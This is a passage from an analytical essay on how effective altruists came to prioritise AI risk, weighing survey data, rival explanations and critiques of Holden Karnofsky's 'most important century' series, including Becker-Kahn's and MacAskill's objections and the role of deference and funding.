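Other parts of the movement kept a broader program. An attendee at a student-focused conference in Boston in spring 2022 counted five talks on global health, six on animal welfare, and four talks and a panel on AI, correcting a widely shared claim that global health had almost disappeared from the schedule. Robinson (2024), the new head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, announced in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* that the organization would promote the movement's principles above any single cause or set of causes. So three years after the essays, the movement's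 central organization had not adopted AI as its official first priority.

### Rival explanations

The essays were one of several longtermist works drawing members' attention. In April 2022, before ChatGPT and the FTX bankruptcy, Young (2022) asked in *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence* whether global poverty had become less of a priority for the movement. One commenter, Chris Leong, thought it unsurprising that longtermism had gained ground, given Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's forthcoming book. Leong also expected the essays to have been influential, because Karnofsky, as a co-founder of GiveWell, had a lot of credibility among people who worked on global poverty. That credibility could plausibly have given the essays an effect that another writer's argument would not have had, but Leong gave no evidence that anyone had switched causes.

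80,000 Hours had promoted the same priorities for longer and had far more resources for advising people individually. In 2019, respondents who had received its career coaching were 15 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar respondents to choose the long-term future as their one broad area, with a margin of error from 7 to 23 points. Some of them had probably asked for coaching because they already wanted to work on AI, so the coaching itself may have had a smaller effect. A commenter on the 2022 results pointed out that AI safety jobs had also come to dominate the 80,000 Hours job board more and more. Continuing influence of this kind fits the steady rise better than a series published over a single summer does.

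Funding could also have changed opinions by making some causes seem more likely to grow. Leong noted that the FTX Future Fund hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022, while the wider FTX Foundation had set aside about $20 million for charity. That would help explain why several existential risks gained support between 2020 and 2022, but it does much less to explain the next two years. Support for biosecurity and nuclear security fell after FTX collapsed, as one would expect if the money had been sustaining it, but support for AI kept rising.

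Another commenter argued that longtermist groups had received most of the funding for building the movement, so poverty's high rating was impressive given how little had been spent on promoting it. Moss agreed that correcting for this would favor near-term causes but doubted that a simple adjustment was possible. Moss thought much of the shift probably came from the support of prominent people, which is partly separate from funding. Karnofsky was one of those people, but he was also a major funder, so the effects of his writing are difficult to separate from those of his grants.

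MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out about three months before the 2022 survey and covered many risks besides AI, so it may have contributed to the general rise in ratings of existential risk. But agreement with longtermism was slightly lower by 2024, and one might expect it to have kept growing as more people read the book if the book had been very persuasive.

The release of ChatGPT is the best candidate explanation for the last part of AI's rise. It came out partway through the 2022 survey, which ran in November and December, so it could have affected only some of the answers. By 2024, members had seen two years of rapid AI progress, and AI had risen as a cause while most others had fallen. Animal welfare also rose, which ChatGPT does not explain.

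A change in who answered could account for some of the rise in both. The number of people rating causes fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the 2022 respondents called AI a top or near-top priority, and that nobody changed their mind or joined afterward. If 44% of the 1,150 people who left had held that view, only somewhat less than the overall 60%, the share among those who remained would be 70%.

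Such a pattern is plausible because a movement known for AI will attract people who already care about it and lose some who don't. In the supplementary survey, almost a third of respondents thought they would probably not have gotten involved if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time.

For the earlier period, at least one change in the sample was too small to matter much. Highly engaged people made up 49% of respondents in 2020 and 55% in 2022. Applying the 2022 figures for each group to both years gives the share whose highest ratings went only to longtermist causes:

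- with the 2020 mix: 0.49 × 47% + 0.51 × 26% = 36.3%
- with the 2022 mix: 0.55 × 47% + 0.45 × 26% = 37.6%

The growing share of committed members therefore adds only about one percentage point. Rising age works in the opposite direction, because older respondents tend to care more about near-term causes. The average respondent's age rose from 25 in 2014 to 29 in 2022, according to the demographic results of *EA Survey 2022*.

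The most likely explanation is a long-running shift driven by 80,000 Hours and years of argument among members. Longtermist books and money probably helped it continue through 2022, and visible progress in AI probably kept it going when interest in other existential risks faded. The essays may have added to the shift at any point after the summer of 2021, but the ratings can be explained without them.

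### Data that would settle more of it

The survey team could learn much more by following the same people over time. In 2022, it could link respondents' answers to their 2020 answers if they had logged in and agreed to share their data with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The 2020 survey came before the essays and the 2022 survey came after, so linked answers would show how many people changed their minds over that period and how many dropped out. If the survey also asked whether and when people had read the essays, the team could compare readers with everyone else.

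That comparison would need far more people than the 184 whom Hurford and Barnett matched. If people switched causes as often as they did between 2015 and 2017, the comparison would need about 1,000 linked respondents, half of them readers, for an 80% chance of detecting an extra eight-point shift among the readers. Even a clear difference might not be due to the essays, because people who were already coming to favor AI as a cause were more likely to read them. An organizer could avoid this problem by assigning the essays to a random half of the groups in an introductory course and asking everyone to rate causes some months later.

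Exact response dates would help measure the effects of sudden events. The team has already used them to study the FTX collapse. *EA Survey 2022* reports that average satisfaction with the community was 7.16 out of 10 across the 2022 wave but 6.95 among those who answered after the crisis. Comparing AI ratings from just before and just after the release of ChatGPT could reveal an immediate effect, although people who answer late may differ from those who answer early. A more specific check on the essays' influence would use people who found effective altruism through GiveWell. If Leong was right about Karnofsky's credibility with them, they should have moved toward AI after 2021 by more than people who arrived by other routes.

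## Objections to the thesis: definition and starting probability

Some readers never accepted the thesis, including Spencer Becker-Kahn, who first read drafts of the essays in an introductory session for new researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. He was surprised that such capable colleagues accepted an unusual worldview based on informal arguments. In April 2023 he published a long critique on the EA Forum, objecting that Karnofsky had not defined his main claim, had been slow to say how likely it was, and had used style to overcome readers' doubts. He also borrowed William MacAskill's argument that any given century is very unlikely to be the most important one. Most of these objections weaken the claim in the series' title more than the case for working on AI.

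### What "could be the most important" means

Showing that one century is the most important requires either a quantity for comparing centuries or a test that any century could pass or fail. Becker-Kahn found neither in the essays. Karnofsky (2021), in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, gave the phrase two senses. In the first, this century matters most for humanity because humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. In the second, it matters most for all intelligent life in the galaxy because it produces a stable civilization whose values last for billions of years. Becker-Kahn complained that Karnofsky was already arguing for his claim while still defining it, and compared this to calling 4 the most important number because it equals 2 + 2.

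The gap is real, but a reader can work around much of it. Each sense refers to an event, and people can estimate its probability without a scale of importance. They need a scale only to show that the event matters more than others. For example, a commenter on one of the essays suggested that the world wars or the Cold War might have mattered more, because they offered better chances to influence how AI would eventually arrive. Karnofsky replied that the effects of actions so long ago were too chaotic to predict. His reply is reasonable, but it changes the measure from how much a century affects the future to how well people can steer those effects.

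Becker-Kahn had a similar complaint about the word "could". Someone who gives the thesis a 1% chance and someone who gives it 60% can both agree that this could be the most important century, so the vague version attracts more agreement than any precise version would. Karnofsky did give a probability, "15-30%", but only in the seventh of the twelve pieces. It comes from multiplying a forecast by two further estimates, each of which he put at 50% or more:

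- transformative AI by 2100, and soon afterward humans are no longer the main force: 2/3 × 1/2 = about 33%
- in addition, whatever replaces them can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization: 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = about 17%

The higher end of the range is therefore for the first sense of the phrase, and the lower end is for the second. The two 50% estimates have much less research behind them than the forecast. If each were 20% instead, the results would be about 13% and 3%. The first number in the chain, which matters most for ranking AI against other causes, would not change.

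### Vivid detail and the word "wild"

People tend to find a more detailed story more believable, although every extra claim that has to be true makes the whole story less likely. Becker-Kahn, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought the essays benefited from this mistake. PASTA, an economic explosion, digital people, misaligned AI and the settlement of the galaxy all sound like parts of a very important century. A reader taking in all of them may not ask which ones have to happen together.

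Karnofsky avoids the mistake in his own estimate by multiplying the probabilities, which gives a smaller number at each step. Some of the details are also alternatives, such as digital people, misaligned AI or something else. Any one of them would be enough to end human control of the world, so adding alternatives makes that outcome more likely. Settling the galaxy is an extra condition, but the danger to people now alive does not depend on it.

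Karnofsky often calls his claims "wild" or "wacky". Becker-Kahn compared this to opening with "this might sound crazy, but", which makes listeners feel that somebody has already dealt with their doubts. He also suspected that young effective altruists found it exciting to believe they were living at such a time. He thought a writer who wants readers to weigh a claim carefully should leave such language out.

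The criticism is fair about style, but Karnofsky also examined the doubt itself. He suggested that people who find a claim too wild usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes it look unlikely. For example, a founder who expects to build the next Google should explain what makes the company different from the millions of other startups. He then worked through several such comparisons for transformative AI, including the number of centuries, the history of economic growth and earlier waves of AI hype.

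On the forum, Becker-Kahn contrasted the essays' informality with Karnofsky's talk of examining strange possibilities "with as much rigor as possible". A commenter objected that Karnofsky was describing a mindset he had developed at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and had never said the blog posts were that rigorous. Becker-Kahn replied that Karnofsky had also written of investing a lot in examining the thesis, so it was fair to put the two statements together. The commenter seems to have the better reading, and another user who had repeated the stronger version of Karnofsky's claim corrected it. The dispute matters only to readers who take the conclusions on trust instead of checking the underlying reports.

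### MacAskill's low starting probability

The most serious objection is older than the essays. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), published two years before Karnofsky's essays, MacAskill had the impression that many longtermists he knew already held a similar belief, giving more than a 30% chance to living at the most influential time ever. He thought it very unlikely that we live at such a time and developed his argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), titled after a remark by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Karnofsky knew the argument well, and MacAskill names him among the people who influenced the paper most.

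MacAskill supplied the kind of measure that Becker-Kahn later found missing from the essays. He defined the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources at that time rather than investing it. Influence in this sense depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but was not influential by this definition.

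The argument starts by treating each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If there will be 100 trillion people, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 10% requires evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A randomized trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. MacAskill could not see how informal arguments about future technology, which few outside critics had examined closely, could provide such strong evidence.

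Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, so a low probability alone is no reason to doubt the order we see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the obvious explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thought the same applied to people who conclude that they live at the most influential time, and that a flaw in their reasoning is a better explanation than extraordinary luck. People notice the importance of events around them more easily than that of distant ones, and those who want more action on extinction risk may overstate the case for it. He cited the Chinese philosopher Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify the known world because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

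Karnofsky distrusted this way of thinking because some people presumably will live in the most important century, and a rule that reliably persuades them otherwise is dangerous. He has a point, but a rule that never misses the real case may produce many false alarms. Suppose that there are 1,000 centuries, that people in the most important one recognize it, and that a convincing but mistaken argument appears in one of every hundred ordinary centuries. People would then be wrongly convinced in about ten centuries and rightly convinced in one. Someone who finds such an argument convincing would have about a 9% chance of being right. That is too low to justify believing the conclusion, but it is a high probability for a danger that people could do something about.

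### Which centuries to compare

Karnofsky stated the objection against himself in terms of centuries. If civilization lasts for billions of years, it will contain tens of millions of centuries, so the chance that a randomly chosen one is the most important is less than 1 in 10 million. How much evidence it would take to overcome that follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × Bayes factor

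The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the thesis is true than if it is false. A starting probability of 1 in 10 million equals odds of about 0.0000001. Karnofsky's 15% equals odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176, and his 30% equals odds of 0.429. Dividing Karnofsky's odds by the starting odds gives a Bayes factor of between 1.8 million and 4.3 million.

Karnofsky replied that this century is clearly unusual, even without considering AI. People who live this early in a very long history have a better chance of shaping what follows. The world economy has also grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. He supposed that humanity will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 100,000 years, which gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. He admitted that this was still only about a hundredth of his own estimate.

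A narrower comparison shows how much depends on this choice. Karnofsky mentions that the current rate of growth can last for at most another 80 centuries or so. He uses this only as a sign that the present is unusual, but as an illustration, it could also define the set of centuries to compare:

| Centuries compared | Factor needed for 15% | Factor needed for 30% | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
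| 10 million | 1.8 million | 4.3 million | Every century of a very long future is an equally good candidate |
| 1,000 | About 180 | About 430 | The launch happens within 100,000 years and is equally likely in each century |
| 80 (illustration) | 14 | 34 | The most important century falls while growth like today's is still possible, and is equally likely to be any of those centuries |

If each independent piece of evidence contributed a factor of 3, meeting the first standard would take thirteen or fourteen pieces and meeting the last would take about three.

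The first comparison is hard to defend for the claims Karnofsky made. Both claims describe a transition, and a transition away from human control can happen only while humans are still in control, so the billions of years afterward are not candidates. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* notes that MacAskill himself mentioned a related point in a footnote, that extinction or permanently fixed values would leave fewer future people to compare with.

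The last comparison is probably too generous. Becker-Kahn objected that Karnofsky never explains why a century of fast growth should be more likely to produce transformative AI. One possible reason is that inventions come faster with more researchers and computing power, but that would apply to the next several centuries as well as this one. MacAskill had some sympathy for the argument from growth but thought it pointed to the next few thousand years rather than to today. He added that rapid change may even make very long-term plans harder to carry out.

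Growth could also be past its peak. Another commenter pointed out in 2021 that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its annual growth rate fell from around 6% to around 3%. In the past, three doublings had normally brought faster growth. Karnofsky agreed that the slowdown was important. He said that based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of explosive growth this century at perhaps 5 to 10%, and that his higher estimate came mainly from evidence about AI.

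For ranking causes, it makes more sense to ask how likely transformative AI is than how special the century is. Moving from the 20% chance by 2100 in the "semi-informative priors" report to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires multiplying the odds by only 8, which detailed evidence about AI could plausibly justify. Most of the remaining burden of proof falls on his claims about what happens after transformative AI arrives.

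One of Becker-Kahn's objections does apply to the AI forecasts themselves. Karnofsky wrote that people should be open to very strange changes over several decades, and that this makes careful forecasts credible even if they involve a lot of guesswork. Becker-Kahn answered that uncertainty can move a date in either direction. If someone's best guess is 2060, as Karnofsky's was, greater uncertainty makes transformative AI this century less likely, because more of the probability falls after 2100, whereas it makes it more likely for someone whose best guess is 2200. A general openness to surprise therefore can't replace evidence for an early date, which the argument for prioritizing AI for the sake of people now alive requires.

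### Two weak points Karnofsky named himself

Soon after the series ended, Karnofsky published two posts about the weakest parts of his argument. The first raises a bigger problem for the AI case than most of what Becker-Kahn wrote. In that post, *Weak point in “most important century”: full automation*, Karnofsky (2021) conceded that the consequences he described require nearly complete automation of research. AI that could do 99% of the work might have much less effect, because the last 1% could delay the whole project. If one task in a hundred is an experiment that takes five years, the project takes at least five years, however fast the other 99 are.

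Karnofsky listed several possible bottlenecks. AI systems might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory approval. He also acknowledged that the researchers whose survey answers he cited might have been imagining a slightly weaker kind of AI with much smaller effects.

He replied that AI would not have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since each helps to produce more of the others. He admitted that he had not shown this convincingly and had relied partly on his sense of which people in the debate were well informed. If he is wrong, the stakes are lower and people have more time to react. That would weaken the case for prioritizing AI but not eliminate it, because AI could still be dangerous without automating everything.

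The second post, *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (Karnofsky, 2021), discusses whether a society could fix its rulers or values for billions of years. Karnofsky called his earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. He argued that societies change today partly because rulers die, new generations replace old ones and governments cannot watch everybody, and that these conditions need not hold for digital people. He was less sure that competition between societies would end, an objection raised on the blog Overcoming Bias, because advanced technology would not obviously stop one society from attacking another.

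Karnofsky thought that most of the spirit of the thesis would survive without lock-in, since this century would still be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans. He also argued that even if the future stayed free and unpredictable, this could be the most important century if it was when people secured that freedom. The title would then fit both a locked-in future and a free one, as long as this century decided between them, which is the kind of flexibility Becker-Kahn complained about.

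Rejecting the claim that values can be locked in only slightly weakens the case for AI work that rests on the interests of people alive today. It does more to weaken longtermist arguments for influencing which values or governments prevail, because later generations could undo the result. But extinction is permanent with or without lock-in, so the longtermist case for preventing AI from killing everyone is much less affected.

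### Does it matter whether the title is true?

A commenter on an animated version of the series asked whether anybody's choices would change if this turned out to be only the 17th most important century. In 2021, another commenter had made a similar point to Karnofsky, arguing that if AI causes a revolution at least as big as the industrial one, but several more of that size follow in later centuries, the series' title is much less likely to be true. The reasons to prepare for AI, however, would be almost the same. That commenter wanted Karnofsky to argue simply that AI will be a very big deal.

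Karnofsky replied that he had struggled with the wording, and that "extraordinarily important century" did not convey how strong his claim was. He accepted that the title could be false while the general idea was right, and wrote in the post on lock-in that he cared more about drawing attention to a neglected issue than about whether the title was true. Becker-Kahn saw this as a way to avoid criticism, since Karnofsky was still writing in 2023 about how to "help with the most important century". The complaint about the slogan is fair, but a funder choosing between AI and malaria nets does not need the slogan to be literally true.

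MacAskill thought the ranking could change what people should do. If a later time will be more influential, longtermists should consider investing their resources and passing them on. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. He also argued that anyone who cannot believe we are among the most influential people ever must reject the scenario in which superintelligent AI determines the entire future.

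A skeptic can reject that story and still expect AI to do great harm within decades, which leaves much less time to invest. Money invested at the same rate in 2021 would grow less than sevenfold by 2060, and it would be of little use if people had already lost control by then. MacAskill also counts increasing the number of people who want to do good impartially as investment, which covers much of what Karnofsky asked of readers in 2021. The two disagreed far more about the probability of the thesis than about what an ordinary reader should do.

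## Did speculative forecasts become consensus?

Becker-Kahn objected to both the thesis and the way effective altruists came to believe it. Critics who share this second concern describe a loop in which a few researchers make an uncertain forecast and their funder retells it in plain language. Newcomers adopt it, partly because people they respect already have. Later newcomers see how many thoughtful people agree and treat that agreement as further evidence.

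The first half of the loop certainly happened. Cotra and other Open Philanthropy researchers made the forecasts, and Karnofsky, who co-led the foundation, retold them. In his roadmap to the series on Cold Takes, he describes many of the posts as summaries of longer analyses by other people. It is harder to establish whether readers then mistook repetition for confirmation.

### Why ten believers may count as one

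Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2060, or odds of 1 to 4. They then read a report concluding that it will probably arrive by then. If researchers are three times as likely to reach that conclusion when it is true as when it is false, the reader's odds triple to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

Now suppose that instead of reading the report, the same person meets ten people who all expect transformative AI by 2060. If each of them had studied the question separately, and as reliably as the researcher, their agreement would be overwhelming:

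1/4 × 3^10 = about 14,800 to 1, or more than 99.99%

But if all ten got their opinion from that one report, the answer is still 43%.

Most real cases fall in between, because people read the same report and then adjust its conclusion a little. If n people give equally reliable estimates, and r is the correlation between their errors, the average is worth as much as this number of independent estimates:

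n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten people and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 1.2.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that effective altruists were making this mistake. Many could say when they expected advanced AI, but few seemed to have worked out a date themselves. Clarke worried that people were treating each other's dates as independent when they all came from the same ten or so people, which could lead the community to think it had more or less settled the question. Clarke proposed that people say whose forecast they were repeating.

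A commenter on that post described a case from 2018, when more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter tracked down a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning. The prediction came true about a year later, but the people repeating it had added nothing to what Hassabis knew.

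Hearing the reasons doesn't fully solve the problem. Another commenter pointed out that people who accept a date along with some technical arguments may really be trusting the speaker and using the arguments as an excuse. Karnofsky's essay on biological anchors could easily have this effect, because a beginner can follow every step of the method it explains and still not know enough to judge whether the human brain is a sensible yardstick for AI.

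Clarke then surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, who named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023). "Myself" and Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Karnofsky was in the next group, with Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

Clarke also grouped people whose views rest on similar assumptions. One group, the "Open Philanthropy cluster", contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report. A respondent who named Cotra first and Karnofsky second was therefore partly naming the same source twice. The responses are good evidence that many people's dates came from a few connected researchers, which is the first part of the charge. They also suggest that forum users trusted the person who made the forecast more than the person who popularized it,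 though some may have discovered Cotra's work through Karnofsky.

The survey is weaker evidence of uncritical agreement. More respondents said they relied on their own judgment than Clarke had expected, and the others varied more in whom they trusted. One commenter suspected that respondents had overstated their independence, since forum users admire people who form their own views. Anyone could take the survey, and no question covered whether respondents treated other people's agreement as extra evidence, which would make the agreement self-reinforcing.

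### The introductory session in Oxford

Becker-Kahn's account of the introductory session at the Future of Humanity Institute is the most direct testimony about how people received the essays. He recalled that his colleagues seemed to be "totally buying into" the worldview, and wrote that he had seen the same thing many times since.

He thought deference was only part of the explanation. He also saw a "susceptibility towards big, exciting, and unlikely claims" that came from the community's culture. In his view, the unlikeliness was part of the appeal, because it let people feel they belonged to a club that had spotted urgent truths the rest of the world had missed. If he was right, Clarke's remedy would not help much, because people who are attracted to an idea will sincerely report that the arguments convinced them.

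The account is one person's memory of a discussion held about two years earlier, and he doesn't report what anyone said. New researchers might also have kept their doubts to themselves during an introductory session, particularly about a draft by the co-head of a major funder. The account does show that a mathematically trained newcomer could read the essays, look for criticism and find very little.

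Public criticism was slow to appear as well. Becker-Kahn's critique came out 19 months after the series ended, and its first commenter was surprised that nobody had rigorously examined a text that was becoming standard introductory reading. Becker-Kahn blamed this partly on the essays' vagueness, since making a vague claim precise enough to attack takes a lot of work, and many people who are unimpressed don't bother. Readers may then take the lack of criticism as a good sign. He also thought readers had given Karnofsky too much benefit of the doubt.

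Joey (2022), in *Deference Culture in EA*, offered a less dramatic explanation for deference. Many effective altruists discovered the movement through GiveWell, which exists because evaluating charities is difficult and a full-time team does it better than individual donors can, so it makes sense for donors to follow its advice. Joey often met highly involved members who also deferred to others when choosing a cause or career, without investigating either.

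The extension is risky because GiveWell's researchers can check their estimates against trials and death rates, while someone forecasting AI decades ahead may wait most of a career to learn whether the forecast was accurate.

### Long arguments lose their critics

Becker-Kahn expected believers to say that he hadn't engaged with the arguments. He answered with a point from the economist Philip Trammell, who had noticed that a long argument tends to lose its critics along the way. Suppose 1,000 people start reading a ten-step argument, and 10% of those who reach each step reject it and stop:

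| Step | People who consider it | People who reject it and stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 |
| 5 | 656 | 66 |
| 10 | 387 | 39 |

About 349 people, or 35%, accept the conclusion. The other 65% reject the argument, but at ten different steps, and each of them disagrees with 90% of the people who considered the step where they stopped. The believers can feel very secure, because nine in ten of the people who heard the whole case agree with them, and for each objection they know an answer that most people find satisfactory.

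Trammell also described a version in which the filtering happens by chance. An argument may seem better or worse to a particular person than it really is. Those who happen to find the first round convincing stay for the second, so only people already leaning toward the conclusion hear the later arguments. If randomly chosen people had to hear every argument, most might remain unpersuaded.

The essays may well show this effect, because they begin with the settlement of the galaxy and reach the AI forecasts much later. Someone who found the opening silly probably didn't join a reading group to discuss the rest. But a long and difficult argument would lose people too, even if it were correct. Most people who start a hard mathematical proof give up, and those who finish it are right to believe it. Trammell's point shows that agreement among the people who stayed is weak evidence, not that they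 are wrong.

One way to avoid this filter is to recruit reviewers who did not choose the subject themselves. Open Philanthropy did some of this. According to Karnofsky, machine learning researchers reviewed the biological anchors report, economists reviewed the report on explosive growth, and academics who study probability reviewed the "semi-informative priors" report. Some reviewers disagreed significantly, but he did not think any had found a conflict with an established expert consensus.

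Each of these reviews covered one report, so each reviewer judged only one step of the argument. Karnofsky doesn't mention an outside review of the whole argument, where small doubts about each step would add up. Two of the reports he relied on, a projection of long-run economic growth and a history of past AI forecasts, had no review of their own, although the reviewed report on explosive growth included much of the growth projection.

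### Money and the cost of criticism

People may also keep quiet about an argument because its author can fund them. *Doing EA Better* makes this case at length. About ten anonymous effective altruists published it in early 2023, having written most of it before FTX collapsed. They mention Karnofsky only as a leader of Open Philanthropy and do not discuss his essays, but part of their complaint fits the series closely. In their view, the movement treated seniority as expertise, informal blog posts by prominent members became canon and filled reading lists, and newcomers then spoke confidently about subjects that were much more contested than they realized.

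The criticism doesn't fit Karnofsky's essays perfectly. He published posts about the weak points in his own argument, and his main sources had been reviewed more than a typical blog post. The anonymous critics also noted that people who write such posts often don't want them treated as canon, and that ordinary members can be more orthodox than the originators.

The critics described close ties between the funder and its grantees. Luke Muehlhauser, for example, left his job running MIRI to join Open Philanthropy in 2015. Less than two years later, the foundation gave MIRI $500,000, and its grants to MIRI totaled over $14 million. About a tenth of Open Philanthropy's staff had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Becker-Kahn read the drafts. The critics argued that in such a small network, a researcher with unpopular views could reasonably fear that word would spread from one funder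 to the next. They did not accuse Muehlhauser or anyone else they named of misconduct.

Their main example was a paper by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers who criticized the movement's usual approach to existential risk. The paper went through 27 revisions to make its tone acceptable. Senior scholars still tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. The pressure came from colleagues guessing what funders wanted, so a foundation can discourage criticism without asking anyone to be quiet, and a promise of tolerance may not change much. The critics believed funders were sincere when they said they welcomed disagreement, but did not trust the promise enough to sign their names.

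Becker-Kahn's experience suggests otherwise. Under his own name, he criticized a prominent funder's best-known writing, and he thanked Open Philanthropy for supporting him at some point while he worked on the critique. EA Forum users did not bury his post, which has 122 points, more than Karnofsky's essay on AI timelines. Points are only a rough sign of approval, because some established users' votes count 10 or even 16 times as much as a new user's, according to *Doing EA Better*.

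The same anonymous critics would probably have replied that the movement welcomes some kinds of criticism more than others. In their experience, people were happy to hear that an estimate should be 12% higher, but became defensive when someone questioned basic methods or influential individuals. Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, which paid for challenges to its forecasts, mostly invited criticism of estimates. Becker-Kahn's post questioned an influential individual and did well anyway, but anyone who stayed silent because of the pressure would not have published a post.

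Karnofsky's personal interests were a separate problem. He disclosed that he was married to Daniela Amodei, and her company stood to benefit if people believed that powerful AI was coming soon and that careful companies should build it. The disclosure gave readers a reason to be careful, but not a way to judge how much to discount his conclusions.

In 2016, before Anthropic existed, Karnofsky already gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, so the company's interests cannot explain where his forecast came from. His sources are a better reason for caution. He credited Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, among others, and both went to work at OpenAI. Karnofsky warned against relying only on people who build AI to predict when it will transform the world, comparing this to letting solar or oil companies forecast climate change. His own sources were more varied,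 but his warning applies to some of the people who influenced him most.

### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky had anticipated much of this criticism. In his essay on the state of expert opinion, he wrote out a skeptic's reaction, including the worry that the thesis was "a story smart people are telling themselves" about their place in history. He agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, and that no expert consensus supported his claims. He disagreed only with the skeptic's conclusion that people should wait until hundreds or thousands of experts had studied the question and reached a consensus.

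Karnofsky doubted that a field devoted to forecasting transformative AI would appear on its own, since the question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy. He compared such forecasting to predicting an election or trading shares, which differ from studying politics or economics. He feared that AI could resemble a slower and more dangerous version of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the evidence is available early but institutions don't know how to respond to it. He was willing to accept "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" because someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to act on a new danger.

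That is a reasonable trade when acting requires little sacrifice and mistakes are easy to undo. Researching AI risk and learning about policy meet both conditions, and in 2021 he asked most readers for little more. It is a much worse trade for actions that could make AI more dangerous, such as helping a favored company get ahead, because people who are deluding themselves may then harm everyone else.

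Karnofsky also argued that publishing the thesis was the best way to find its mistakes. Early conversations with AI researchers and economists had not tested it properly, because he and his colleagues had only vague versions of the arguments, mostly or entirely picked up from others. He believed the thesis more strongly after the reports and their reviews, but acknowledged that people with devastating objections might find the subject too silly to discuss. He hoped they would speak up if the thesis became "better-known, more widely accepted, and more influential."

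Some readers accepted the invitation. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* criticizes that essay, including how Karnofsky communicated his claims. A group wrote it for a challenge run by Training for Good, which asked participants to look for flaws in influential work. Both this critique and Becker-Kahn's depended on having a published text to criticize.

Karnofsky was right that writing the argument down would help critics, but he did not explain why greater acceptance would. Although a well-known claim attracts critics from outside, wide acceptance within a movement can discourage criticism there, particularly if the movement also provides people's jobs, grants and friends.

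He also reassured readers that his probabilities were not far from those of AI researchers. He had cited a survey implying about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 70% by 2100. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a later analysis of such surveys, gives the median expert forecast as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103 for full automation, a more demanding milestone. The near-term date is twelve years later, but the chance for the century is about the same. Expert opinion therefore supported his claim about this century more than his claim about the next fifteen years. He considered that support weak, because the researchers did not seem to have thought very hard about the question.

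### Agreement on the priority, not the forecast

Surveys do not show that the essays produced a consensus on their thesis. In 2022, only about a quarter of effective altruists agreed that most of the future's value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds, although by 2024 most rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority. Open Philanthropy's staff said they had no shared view on when advanced AI would arrive. One longtermist researcher put the chance of transformative AI this century at about 20%, less than a third of Karnofsky's figure. The researcher found several arguments by Open Philanthropy staff less convincing than expected, but still considered work on transformative AI one of the best options for longtermists.

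People mainly came to share the conclusion that AI deserves a lot of attention. They could do so while disagreeing about the premises for two very different reasons. The conclusion may be robust, so that someone who thinks transformative AI is 20% likely and someone who thinks it is 67% likely both have good reason to work on it. Or people may have adopted the conclusion from others without ever settling on premises of their own. Finding out which is true would require asking people to explain their reasons.

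Someone who had spoken individually with roughly 75 fellows in AI safety and governance programs concluded that a large fraction could not make the case that AI is dangerous without appealing to authority. The programs last only 8 to 12 weeks, mentors want progress on their own research, and future employers want to see a finished paper. It is also embarrassing to tell colleagues in an AI risk fellowship that you don't know why AI is a risk.

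These were informal impressions rather than test results, mostly about people in governance, and the writer admitted to having the same problem. The writer also took seriously the possibility that researchers develop a deeper understanding by doing research. But the conversations are some of the best evidence that deference continued after the essays were no longer new, though to different authorities. The writer thought fellows could manage for a while by relying on the recommendations of 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and did not mention Karnofsky's forecasts.

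No one can investigate everything, so some deference is unavoidable. *Tools for deferring gracefully* warns that deference can make many people fail in the same way at once and give the false impression that a question is settled. It suggests choosing one important question every month or year to start learning about in depth, and deferring on the others for now. For a movement that wants to rank causes, having enough people check the case for AI independently, and having the rest know who those people are, matters more than having every member check it.

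### A complaint from the other direction

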